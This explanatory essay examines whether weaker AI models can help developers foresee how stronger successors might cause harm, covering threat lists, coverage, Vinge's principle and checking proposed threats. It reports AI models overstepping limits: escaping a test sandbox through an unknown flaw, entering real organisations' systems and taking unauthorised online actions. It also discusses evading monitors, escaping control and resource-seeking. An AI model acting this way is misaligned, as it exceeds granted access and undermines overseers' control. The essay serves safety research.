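# Using AI systems to anticipate the strategies of more capable AI systems

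## What does it mean to use one AI to anticipate a stronger one?

Companies that build advanced AI systems try to work out how a new system could cause serious harm, so that protections are ready before anyone uses it. Human specialists in biology, computer security and machine learning have done most of this work by thinking of ways things could go wrong. A system more capable than those specialists may find ways they would not think of. One proposal is to use existing AI systems to help people foresee what the next ones could do.

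### Safety frameworks and the hazards nobody listed

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a document committing the company to protective steps as its models improve. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Most frameworks center on a conditional promise. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) says that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer holds back release or further development until they are. In the paper's example, if a model could coach a beginner through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer may release it only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. The developer must also guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) well enough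 that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them.

The "if" half of such a promise is a trigger, a condition named in advance that, once met, requires a stated protective step. Anthropic has a trigger for when AI assistance doubles the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. On November 10, 2026, it announced in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and that it had written a day earlier that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. A developer can therefore act on a forecast, but Anthropic could do so here only because someone had already thought of the hazard and written it down.

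AI companies' safety frameworks trigger a response only to hazards that someone has named. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that most cover three threats: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Fewer companies test for models that copy themselves to other servers or feign agreement with their developers' aims. Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by analysing the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, so the thresholds are only as good as the analysts' foresight. OpenAI reserves its highest level for unprecedented kinds of threat, but it looks for them within three categories it has already chosen.

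Developers know about this limit. When Anthropic (2026) introduced the third version of its framework, it explained that it had defined the early safety levels in detail and left the later ones largely blank, because it was hard to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. The Carnegie Endowment paper concedes that risks no one has thought of yet may turn out to matter more than the listed ones. But it argues that one protection often works against many threats, including unlisted ones, and gives strong security for model weights as an example. That seems right for theft, but securing the weights does much less to stop a model from causing harm with access its developer gave it.

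A careful list of possible attacks can still miss one, as an early and fairly small case shows. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a program that wrote automatic replies on Twitter. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked the attack that came. Google DeepMind (2022) recalls that Microsoft took Tay down within 16 hours, after several users got it to send racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers.

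### A developer questions its own model

Suppose a developer has finished one model, N, and is preparing its successor, N+1. The developer plans to offer N+1 as a coding agent with internet access, which can take a programming task and write, run and correct the code by itself. Before the release, the safety staff ask N how N+1 could cause serious harm when used this way.

Model N, the assistant, is the AI system that people use to anticipate another system's behaviour. Model N+1, the target system, is the one whose possible strategies they want to know. The capability gap is the difference in general ability between the two, as measured by benchmark scores or by ratings like those of chess players. It may be small, as between two successive releases, or large, if people want to look several generations ahead.

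The exercise produces a threat list, which contains the harmful strategies or events identified in the analysis. Model N might write that the agent could use a password left in a customer's files to enter other systems, slip a flaw into code that many companies rely on, or switch off the logs that record its actions. The staff remove entries that make no sense and add their own.

How good is the list? The measure that matters is coverage, the share of the strategies actually open to the target system that the list contains. If S is the set of harmful strategies open to N+1 and T is the threat list, then

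$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|T \cap S|}{|S|}$$

Say N+1 has 40 harmful strategies open to it, and a list of 100 entries includes 30 of them. Coverage is 75%. The other 70 entries describe things N+1 could not do; they cost the staff time and leave coverage where it was. A list can therefore grow very long without getting any better. (The formula also counts every strategy equally, although missing one catastrophic strategy could matter more than missing nine minor ones.)

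Nobody can count S. A developer who knew every strategy open to N+1 would not need the list. Researchers therefore have to estimate coverage from stand-ins, such as models in which they have deliberately planted flaws, and then argue that the result carries over to the real case. Developers already depend on such arguments. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the case that misaligned models pose little risk rests on eight claims, including that the company's threat modeling is sufficient, which is a claim about coverage even though the report does not use that word.

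Events in 2026 closely resembled the example of the coding agent. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and had reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how the company reviewed its own records in response and found that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, which dated from January and which Anthropic found in August. It also explains the cause. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

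In those four cases the access was accidental. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in its own test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The models in all of these Claude tests ran without the safeguards included in released versions, so the tests do not show how often a customer would encounter such behaviour, but they do show that the staff's question to model N is now an ordinary one.

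### Listing, searching and forecasting

Model N could help the staff in quite different ways, and evidence that it does one of them well says little about the others.

The weaker model can list threats, as above. This needs only a description of N+1 and its job, so the staff can start before N+1 exists. The output is text, and someone has to decide which of the listed threats are real.

Model N can also run an automated adversarial search, in which one AI system generates and scores many tests to find failures in another. It would write thousands of programming tasks, some with a stray password or an unguarded server, give them to the stronger model, N+1, and score what N+1 does. It would then base new tests on the high-scoring ones. A failure found this way is recorded behavior, and staff can rerun the test to confirm it. The search can find failures that nobody listed beforehand, although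 the scoring rule still reflects someone's idea of what counts as harm.

But a search needs a target that people can run, in situations where running it is safe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sees this as a central difficulty in controlling an AI's motivations. To learn directly whether a system would refuse a real opportunity to escape human control, someone would have to give it that opportunity, and they might not get a second try. Developers must therefore test on safe inputs and infer behaviour on dangerous ones. Some inputs also cannot be tested at all. For example, nobody can observe today how a model would act if it were much more intelligent than it is. Fewer tests are safe as models improve, because a model that is good enough at hacking is dangerous on almost any network. Carlsmith is still hopeful about AI labour, because researchers can test a model on an enormous range of safe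 inputs, quickly and at low cost, which they could never do with a person, and AI systems can do much of that testing.

Finally, model N can act as an AI forecaster, a language-model system that assigns probabilities to future events. The staff might ask how likely it is that, within six months of release, a customer will report that N+1 entered a system without permission. Unlike a bare list, a probability helps them decide which protection to build first. People can also check the forecast against what happens, but that may be too late for the event in question, so trust in the forecaster has to come from its record on other questions. The forecasts also cover only the events that the staff think to ask about.

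The staff need to know the kinds of harm to guard against, so model N does not have to predict the exact moves of N+1. According to an argument named after the writer Vernor Vinge, a less capable mind cannot predict the exact moves of a more capable one.

### Where the proposal came from

The idea of letting people and a weaker model examine a stronger one goes back at least to amplification, a scheme proposed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a process in which developers train a model to imitate a human who can consult that model when answering questions. This yields a better model, which the human then consults in the next round of training. In the version with oversight, a human also uses the previous model to inspect the current one for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour. In the running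 example, a staff member would use N to inspect N+1.

Hubinger sees two weak points. The new model may become stronger than the overseer it learned to imitate, for instance by finding a more compact way to do the same work. Even an overseer that is stronger overall may miss deception if hiding it is easier than detecting it.

In 2021, Christiano wrote about red teams, the people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. He hoped that AI companies would build large departments to search for any input on which a powerful model would deliberately do harm. He expected machines to do a growing share of the searching, and he wanted people to test the red teams with artificial cases. He thought that if the plan failed, the most likely reason would be that the target was so much smarter than the red team and all the AI helpers it could trust that it caused trouble in ways too subtle for them to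 notice.

OpenAI started a research programme based on this idea in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team with a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, and four years to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. The goal was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. AI systems would help evaluate other AI systems, and automated searches would look for problematic behaviour. The team would also deliberately train misaligned models to confirm that its methods detected the worst kinds of misalignment. The newsletter *AISN #14* described the step the plan depends on most: the first automated researcher would align a somewhat more capable system, which would then align a more capable one. A related strategy is bootstrapping, in which each generation of AI helps people understand and prepare for the next.

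OpenAI's plan was mainly about making systems safe. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives foresight a larger role. It starts from the observation that people handle new challenges better when they can see them coming, and identifies three groups of AI applications that could lower the risk of an existential catastrophe: tools that help people know and plan, tools that help rival groups reach agreements, and tools aimed at a particular danger, such as automated safety research. Forecasting systems belong to the first group, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt value them most for predicting new technologies and their strategic consequences.

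Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that the market will eventually supply such tools. Deliberate effort might speed up the most profitable applications by only weeks or months, and neglected ones by a year or more. They argue that even small gains can matter while AI is improving quickly, because they can change the order in which tools and dangerous capabilities arrive. If a dangerous capability is due in June and a tool that could warn of it is due in August, speeding up the tool by three months would make it available in May. This takes fairly mundane work, such as collecting training data (like records of past mistakes), building tests that developers can aim at, setting aside computing power, and getting institutions ready to use the results. One group can do most of this alone, whereas delaying a dangerous capability often requires rivals to agree.

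The essay also acknowledges that tools for coordination could help a small clique take power, and that better models will soon make some of today's work obsolete. A larger problem for anticipating stronger systems is that the essay argues for building forecasting tools without testing whether they can forecast developments that have no precedent, even though its case depends on that ability.

### From plan to practice

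When Anthropic wrote its first framework in 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. By late 2026, developers use them to carry out long research and engineering tasks. In August, Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic says Claude writes a large majority of the code the company merges into its products, and that AI assistance has made its research significantly faster. The same month, SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) described an unreleased system, "Model 2", that is more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and already in heavy use inside the company. So a developer's best assistant may be a model the public has never seen, and a target system may also be in use inside the company well before any release.

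Some of the help from AI has reached a scale that people could not match. To check for incidents it had missed, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter flagged. The search found the four known cases again and no others as severe.

Automated search has also gone from a plan to a working system. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method for finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons safeguards. The method had to at least match all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for such finds. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal with an automated system in October, nearly three months early. This is a strong result, but people had already defined what counts as a failure on this task, and the staff who question model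 N about model N+1 have no such definition.

How much they should rely on the answer depends first on whether assistants get better at finding strategies as fast as target systems gain them. The same progress that improves the developer's assistant also makes the target system more capable. If N+1 has 60 harmful strategies open to it instead of 40, a list that includes the same 30 covers only half of them.

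It also depends on whether the assistant misses the same strategies as everyone else. Suppose the staff consult a second assistant, as good as the first, about the original 40 strategies. If its mistakes are independent, it will find about three quarters of the ten strategies that the first one missed, leaving two or three. If both assistants learned from the same texts and overlook the same ten, the second adds nothing, and its agreement may make the staff overconfident. The staff may have the same gap, since they wrote or read many of those texts too. So may the target system, at least until it finds a strategy that none of the others had considered. Anthropic's August risk report includes Claude's review of its misalignment assessment of Claude models.

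## Can anyone foresee what a more capable agent will do?

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, never wrote the story he thought important, about the first human with amplified intelligence. He once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell's rejection began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, opens with this episode. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge wrote that other authors ran into "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to imagine what technology might bring. Safety staff who ask model N how model N+1 could cause harm are likewise asking it to describe what a more capable mind would do.

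### Copying a better player

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states the problem as an argument about Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov.

1. Suppose a weaker player could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position.
2. On each turn, that player could work out what Deep Blue would do there and make the same move.
3. The player would then play at least as well as Deep Blue.
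4. But the player is weaker than Deep Blue, so the supposition is false.

Vinge's principle says that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. It doesn't apply to games like tic-tac-toe, where anyone who knows the basic strategies can hold a perfect player to a draw. Nobody has a perfect strategy for computer security, so the principle applies to the more capable system, N+1.

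*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns the argument into a proof by contradiction. A person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would be as smart as a system that is by definition smarter than any person. The proof works only if the predictor is about as fast as the target and has no better tools. Someone who took a year over each move might predict Deep Blue's moves and still lose every game by running out of time. The proof also rules out only precise and consistent prediction, and Yampolskiy accepts that a statistical guess can beat chance.

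In chess, a weaker program can predict a stronger one's moves much better than chance by naming the move it would choose itself. McIlroy-Young, Sen, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, compared the moves that several versions of the program Leela chose in the same positions, taken from human games. The strongest version chose the same move as the weakest 28% of the time and the same move as the next strongest 62% of the time.

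### Predicting the result without the moves

A weak chess player facing Deep Blue cannot predict its next move but can predict that it will win. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty, in which observers become less sure of an agent's actions and more sure of the result as they grow more convinced of its ability.

Uncertainty about a more capable agent's moves differs from uncertainty about a random process, as a thought experiment shows. A weak chess player assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, draws its moves from those probabilities. The player's forecast for the next move is the same against either program, but the player expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move the player thought unlikely, the move probably has an advantage the player missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

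This gives the staff more reason to investigate if N+1 does something odd in a test than if a much weaker model had done the same. But knowing that a capable agent will achieve its goal helps little unless they also know the goal. Deep Blue's programmers gave it the aim of winning, whereas the staff are partly worried that N+1 may have aims nobody intended. They also need some idea of how it would pursue those aims, because protections apply to particular passwords, servers and logs. A threat list consists of concrete accounts of what a misaligned AI would do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses Vingean uncertainty to explain why such accounts are so hard to write, and finds this uncertainty already present wherever current AI systems outperform people.

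### Options the observer cannot imagine

It is hard to foresee what a more capable agent will do, partly because it may use strategies that people cannot conceive of. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls such an agent cognitively uncontainable. In the strong form, people would not recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it. For example, someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house could understand running river water over a surface, but they would not have understood a sketch of an air conditioner because they lacked the physics to see why it would work.

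An agent that is less capable than people overall can still surprise them in this way by searching a part of the domain that they handle badly. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things fit this description. So a small capability gap between N and N+1 does not guarantee a good threat list. But N might think of strategies that the staff would miss, even if N is less capable than they are.

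The staff could try to predict a move ("N+1 will use the password in this file"), an outcome ("N+1 will finish the task") or a set that contains the move ("if N+1 enters another system, it will do so in one of these 30 ways"). The copying argument is about predicting moves, but a threat list is a prediction of a set.

### A list can contain the move

Anyone who knows the rules of chess can list every legal move in a position, and that list is certain to include Deep Blue's next move. The list does not make them a better player, because they still have to choose from it. Even a list of five moves that always included the best one would leave a weak player with most of the difficulty of choosing.

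A chess player must choose one move, but if the developer has the resources, its staff can guard against all 30 ways of entering another system without knowing which one N+1 would use. This is the main reason Vinge's principle does not mean the staff must fail.

Unlike a game, the real world has no rulebook that lists the legal moves. Strategies are also sequences of actions. An agent that chooses among 20 actions at each of ten steps has about ten trillion possible sequences, so N has to leave out nearly all of them, and deciding which ones matter takes some of the judgement that N+1 has and N may lack. Under the strong form of uncontainability, N might also write down a strategy that would work, only for the staff to delete it as nonsense, so coverage also depends on how well the staff can check candidate threats.

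### Kinds of action

N could also predict kinds of action. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, replying to Vinge in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, called unpredictability "a very strong claim". He argued that if nobody could know anything about a world with superintelligence, nobody would have a reason to try to bring it about in one way rather than another.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes three ways to predict what a more capable system will do. If the designers succeed in giving it a goal, one can predict that it will pursue that goal. If they build it from a human template, it may keep some human motives. Finally, some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. The staff can't be sure that N+1's designers succeeded in giving it the goal they intended, and nobody copied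 it from a human brain, so they would mostly rely on the third method.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a mathematical model of an agent that acts in a universe divided into regions and can spend resources in each. Extra resources add to the strategies the agent can carry out, so they never make its best strategy worse. If the best strategy needs them, the agent will take them, unless its goals give it a specific reason not to. It will trade for them only as long as trading brings in more than taking them by force or other means. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare aims like acquiring resources to "put the board into a position where the program has won", which covers a large class of strategies and can be predicted without knowing any of the moves.

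Predictions of this type should become more reliable as the capability gap grows, because a more capable agent is more likely to notice that resources are useful. N could therefore predict with some confidence that N+1 may try to obtain access it was not given. OpenAI's models did this, in a broad sense, when they broke out of their test environment. But they used a software flaw that nobody had known about, and the staff could not have found it by reasoning about the value of resources. Bostrom likewise says that one can predict that an agent will pursue such aims, but not which specific actions it will take.

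The prediction is weaker still if N+1 has no lasting goals. An agent that cares only about finishing today's task has little reason to make sure it still exists next month. Gallow, a philosopher who examines this reasoning, notes that Bostrom urges humility about what goals a superintelligence will have but not about how it will pursue them.

Broad classes also make coverage easy to inflate. A list with the single entry "N+1 does something harmful" covers every strategy in S but is worthless. Coverage is informative only when each entry is specific enough that the staff can use it to build a protection.

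### Limits on what the agent can do

Some strategies are impossible for any agent, however clever. Yampolskiy collects several arguments for this. One is that people understand chemistry well enough to be confident that no intelligence could turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. He also quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who proposes using the laws of physics to rule out possible futures.

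Physical limits are too loose to help with a coding agent, since stealing a password is physically possible. Limits on access are tighter, and the staff can set them. They are also the only reply to Vinge that works against options nobody has imagined. If N+1 cannot write to the logs, every strategy that involves editing them drops out of S, whether or not N has thought of it.

Limiting an agent's access makes its strategies easier to foresee only if the limit is real. Arbital describes a hypothetical tic-tac-toe program that flips its transistors to make a radio, reaches the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. The game is simple, but the machine running it is part of a complicated world. Actual cases have been more mundane, such as the configuration mistake that connected Claude to the internet. Developers also can't cut off access that the product needs. If the developer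 wants to sell N+1 as an agent that uses the internet, it has to allow the largest source of unforeseen strategies.

### More time or more attempts

The copying argument assumes that both players have the same amount of time to think. A reader commenting on Arbital's entry argues that a person could carry out all of Deep Blue's computations by hand and so predict its exact moves. On that view, Deep Blue is only faster than a person, and Vinge's principle applies to it only when time is short. If N+1's advantage were mostly speed, the staff could make up for it by giving N several months to think before the release.

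Vinge had already separated the two advantages, calling a mind that only thinks faster "weakly superhuman" and one that thinks better "strongly superhuman". He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would reach any human insight. If N stands to N+1 as the dog stands to a person, extra time does not help N. Even a difference in speed alone can be too large to make up. A mind a million times slower, the figure Vinge uses in a related example, would need about 2,700 years to match one day's thought.

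Computing the moves by hand also requires a full copy of the program. The person doing it is running Deep Blue very slowly and doesn't need to understand why any of its moves are good.

Still, the dog may be the wrong comparison. The air conditioner would have baffled an eleventh-century builder, but people with brains much like the builder's later invented it. They needed centuries of experiments and written records as well as time to think. A weaker system that can run experiments and build on earlier results may therefore get much further than one that only thinks for longer.

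Repeated attempts work in a similar way. If N has a 1% chance of naming a given strategy on each try, and the tries are independent, then 300 tries will turn it up with a probability of

$$1-(1-0.01)^{300}\approx 95\%$$

More tries don't help if the chance of success on each one is zero, as it would be for the dog. They also don't help much if N keeps producing the same ideas.

### Watching the target and looking inside it

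N could also study N+1 itself. Abram Demski's essay *Vingean Agency* describes Bob, who thinks Alice knows everything he knows and more, so he can predict her only by asking what would serve her goals. This kind of unpredictability disappears if Bob learns more about the world than Alice or can calculate further. Demski gives the example of ants, which seem to simply find the food in a house until the observer knows how they do it.

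Observing an agent's behaviour is of limited use in predicting what it will do next, even when the agent is no more capable than the observer. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*) assume an AI that picks the action it expects to do best, based on an internal model of the world. They call the AI weakly predictable in a new situation if observers can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if they can rule out all but one.

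In their example, a medical AI has learned precisely how well two treatments work. Doctors now want to use it for patients who take a second drug that changes their blood pressure. In the old data, 40% of patients already had the blood pressure that the drug produces. Treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half, which gives treatment 1 an advantage of 0.2 when averaged over all patients. Nobody has seen the other 60% with that blood pressure. The AI might believe that either treatment would be better for every one of them, which moves the total by up to 0.6 in either direction. If Δ is the advantage the AI expects from one treatment over the other, its lowest possible values are

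$$\Delta_{1>0}=0.2-0.6=-0.4,\qquad \Delta_{0>1}=-0.2-0.6=-0.8$$

Observers could rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's lowest value were above zero. Neither treatment's lowest value is above zero, so observers cannot tell from the old data which one the AI will choose.

Observing the AI in more environments narrows the range of what it might do. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI knows that something has changed and observers have no idea how, the observers can rule out nothing, however much behaviour they have seen and however clever they are. The staff are close to this position because they test N+1 on their own servers, while customers will run it on networks the staff have never seen.

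The theorem allows for every internal model consistent with the data, including very strange ones, but real AI systems vary less than that. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how often twelve models showed behaviours such as abandoning a correct answer under pushback. The average behaviour of the other models predicted which situations would trigger these behaviours in a given model with a correlation of 0.53, where 1 would be perfect. On one test of whether agents follow a policy, which is closer to N+1's task, the correlation was −0.09, too weak to be useful for prediction.

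The copying argument does not rule out N+1 predicting its own actions, since N+1 is as capable as itself. Yet models predict their own behaviour poorly. When Blandfort and Pawar described a situation and asked models how they would behave, the correlation between the models' answers and their actual behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.19 when the models were given records of their own past behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model than the three frontier systems in the study, reached 0.28 from the same records. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) likewise found that models had no consistent advantage in explaining their own behaviour over other models trained to explain it. A weaker model with good records of the target's behaviour can therefore predict it better than the target can. However, these tests used situations that people had already written down, so they provide little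 evidence about strategies that no one has thought of.

The developer also has N+1's weights, so in principle N can inspect everything inside it. A commenter on Demski's essay points out that even this may not be enough, because running a large and irreducibly complicated system may be the only way to find out what it will do. The staff would then be testing N+1, and could do so only where it is safe.

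The share of strategies in S that N's list can contain still has to be measured for a given capability gap, amount of time, number of attempts and level of access to N+1. Every entry in the list must be specific enough to guard against. Vinge's principle is compatible with any share from 0 to 100%.

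## Is a threat easier to recognise than to think of?

One way to find two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 is to try dividing it by each prime number in turn. The 23rd division, by 83, is the first to work. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes a single multiplication. This is an example of the generation–verification asymmetry, where checking a proposed answer is easier than finding one.

If threats, like the factors of a large number, are easier to recognise than to find, model N doesn't have to be good at proposing them. Even a strategy that N rarely names will probably turn up after enough independent tries. But nearly all the other tries will produce something else, and the staff will have to pick out the few proposals that matter. More tries can make up for N's weakness at proposing threats only if the staff can check the results quickly and reliably.

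Christiano's 2021 case for red teams relies on this asymmetry. Other people can test what a red team produces. If the team reports that a certain input makes a model do harm, the company can give the model that input and see whether it does. So the company can try thousands of approaches and keep the ones that find failures, and an approach that finds nothing wastes only the effort of trying it.

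The argument assumes that someone will recognise the harm when it occurs. Christiano thought the most likely failure was trouble too subtle for the red team to notice, which is a failure of checking. Some threats on a single list are also much harder to check than others. The staff can test "N+1 will use a password it finds in a customer's files" by leaving a password in some files. Checking "Engineers will stop reading N+1's code carefully" takes expert judgement. The staff may be unable to settle "N+1 will behave well until it is in charge of training its successor" until N+1 is in that position.

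### Checking by running something

A mathematical result from July 2026 shows how large the asymmetry can be. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. According to the conjecture, if one can undo such a map near every point, one can undo it everywhere. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a map in three variables for which this is false:

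$$F(x,y,z)=\begin{pmatrix}(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\ y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)\\ 2x-3x^2y-x^3z\end{pmatrix}$$

The check has two parts. The first is that a quantity called the Jacobian determinant equals −2 at every point. Because it is never zero, the map can be undone near any point. The second is that the map nevertheless sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the result alone doesn't show which point it came from. A reader can confirm this second part by hand. For example, at (1, −3/2, 13/2) the last line gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

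Finding the map was far harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (2026) calls the verification extremely quick but thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to succeed. He points out that about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant all have to vanish, while a general polynomial of this size has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

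Alpöge announced the result in a post on X, quoted in the title of Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Others could check it without trusting him or Fable. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the map with the proof-checking program Isabelle, and they note that other independent checks appeared on the day of the announcement. A threat that people can check in this way is useful even if it comes from an assistant they do not trust.

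Checking a claim by calculation is very different from asking whether it sounds right. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), a blog post from the same week, describes asking Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample appeared. Claude rejected the premise, saying that nobody had found a counterexample. It was answering from memory, and the discovery was only days old. A reviewer who compares each candidate threat with what is already known will tend to make the same mistake, most often with the new threats that the exercise is meant to find.

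Software flaws are often as easy to confirm as the counterexample, since an attack either works or fails. If N flags that a server may accept an expired password, the staff can set up a copy of the server and try to log in with one. Attackers can run the same check. The staff can start looking for such flaws before N+1 exists, but they need N+1 to see what it would do with one.

### Checking by expert judgement

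Many entries in a threat list are plausible stories that nobody can test simply by running them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research, which are similar. Some of the proposals come close to the staff's problem. One responds to a question about an AI that attacks weaknesses in the system controlling it that the developers' own test attacks never probed. The proposal is to measure whether an AI working inside such a system notices things, such as delays, that help it get past the monitor.

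Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about after the discussion. To stop a few proposals from dominating, they let each appear in at most ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, and the models had to pick the proposal in each pair that the researcher preferred.

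The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would get 77%. The models' scores are uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so most are statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although they were then among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

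Some of the errors look fixable. Fable 5 got 48% at its lowest reasoning effort and 60% at its highest. It reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. On the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered it, although their instructions warned against this. Hiding the question raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. If the staff ask N a question and then have an AI system check the answers, the system might likewise rate a threat that fits the question above a more serious one that doesn't.

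The figure of 77% overstates how well experts would judge an ordinary list, because it comes from pairs chosen for being clear. Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Discussion did not improve agreement on average, and the figure afterwards was 49%. Agreement was 68% for judgements that researchers made with strong confidence, but those made up less than a fifth of the comparisons. Misreading caused 17% of the disagreements. Another 23% came from different expectations about things like how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. The staff don't know how N+1 will behave either, which is partly why they want the list.

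Nobody carried out the proposed projects, so the test measures agreement with researchers' preferences. A model that disagrees might sometimes be right. A reader commenting on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, while Fable used little computation and could not search the web. Both might well judge better with more time. But a developer with thousands of candidate threats would struggle to spend even ten minutes on each.

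Models do much better when they can run experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave them eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. The best human expert used an estimated 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same score, although the uncertainty is wide (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by late November. Mowshowitz suspects that the benchmark mostly measures experimental design and that some of its content may have leaked.

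Models can therefore beat the best human expert on a test where experiments show whether an idea was good, but they do worse than people on one where they have to match expert opinion. The tests differ in other ways, including which models took part and how much computation those models could use. Still, the contrast gives the staff a reason to turn questions of judgement into experiments where they can. For example, to find out whether engineers will stop reading N+1's code carefully, the staff could plant flaws in code that N has written and count how many the engineers catch.

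People may have to design those experiments for a while. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) argued in March that AI can suggest precise versions of a vague worry, but that people still have to judge whether a precise version captures it, and expected this to remain true for at least 18 months. For example, someone has to notice that an experiment whose planted flaw is a simple typing error would reveal little about flaws that a capable system has hidden deliberately.

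### Threats that only time can check

No experiment today can show whether N+1 will behave well only until it is in charge of training its successor. The staff could train another model to behave this way and see whether their methods detect it. That would show that the threat is possible, and perhaps that they could catch a crude version of it, but not whether N+1 is such a system.

frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, proposes handing AI systems the safety tasks that anyone can easily score, even if the systems are not trusted. This would free people to build threat models and choose what to measure. One of the questions that frmsaul considers hard to turn into a score is whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. The plan is sensible for getting more work done, but it speeds up work on the threats that are already easiest to check. A developer that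 reports its progress by the number of confirmed and fixed threats could look increasingly safe while the entries that only time can check stay where they were.

### When most candidates are false alarms

Checking also gets harder when real threats are rare. Suppose N proposes 10,000 threats, of which 50 are real. A checker recognises 90% of the real ones and wrongly passes 5% of the others. It passes 45 real threats along with about 497 false ones, so the share of passed entries that are real is

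$$\frac{0.9\times 50}{0.9\times 50+0.05\times 9{,}950}=\frac{45}{542.5}\approx 8\%$$

This checker is very good by the standards of TASTE. Suppose instead that a checker is right 60% of the time, about real and false threats alike. It would pass 30 real threats among about 4,010, or 0.7%, hardly better than the 0.5% in the unchecked pile. At 77%, it would pass about 38 among 2,327, or 1.7%. (Choosing the better of two proposals is a different task from passing or rejecting one, so these figures are only a rough guide.)

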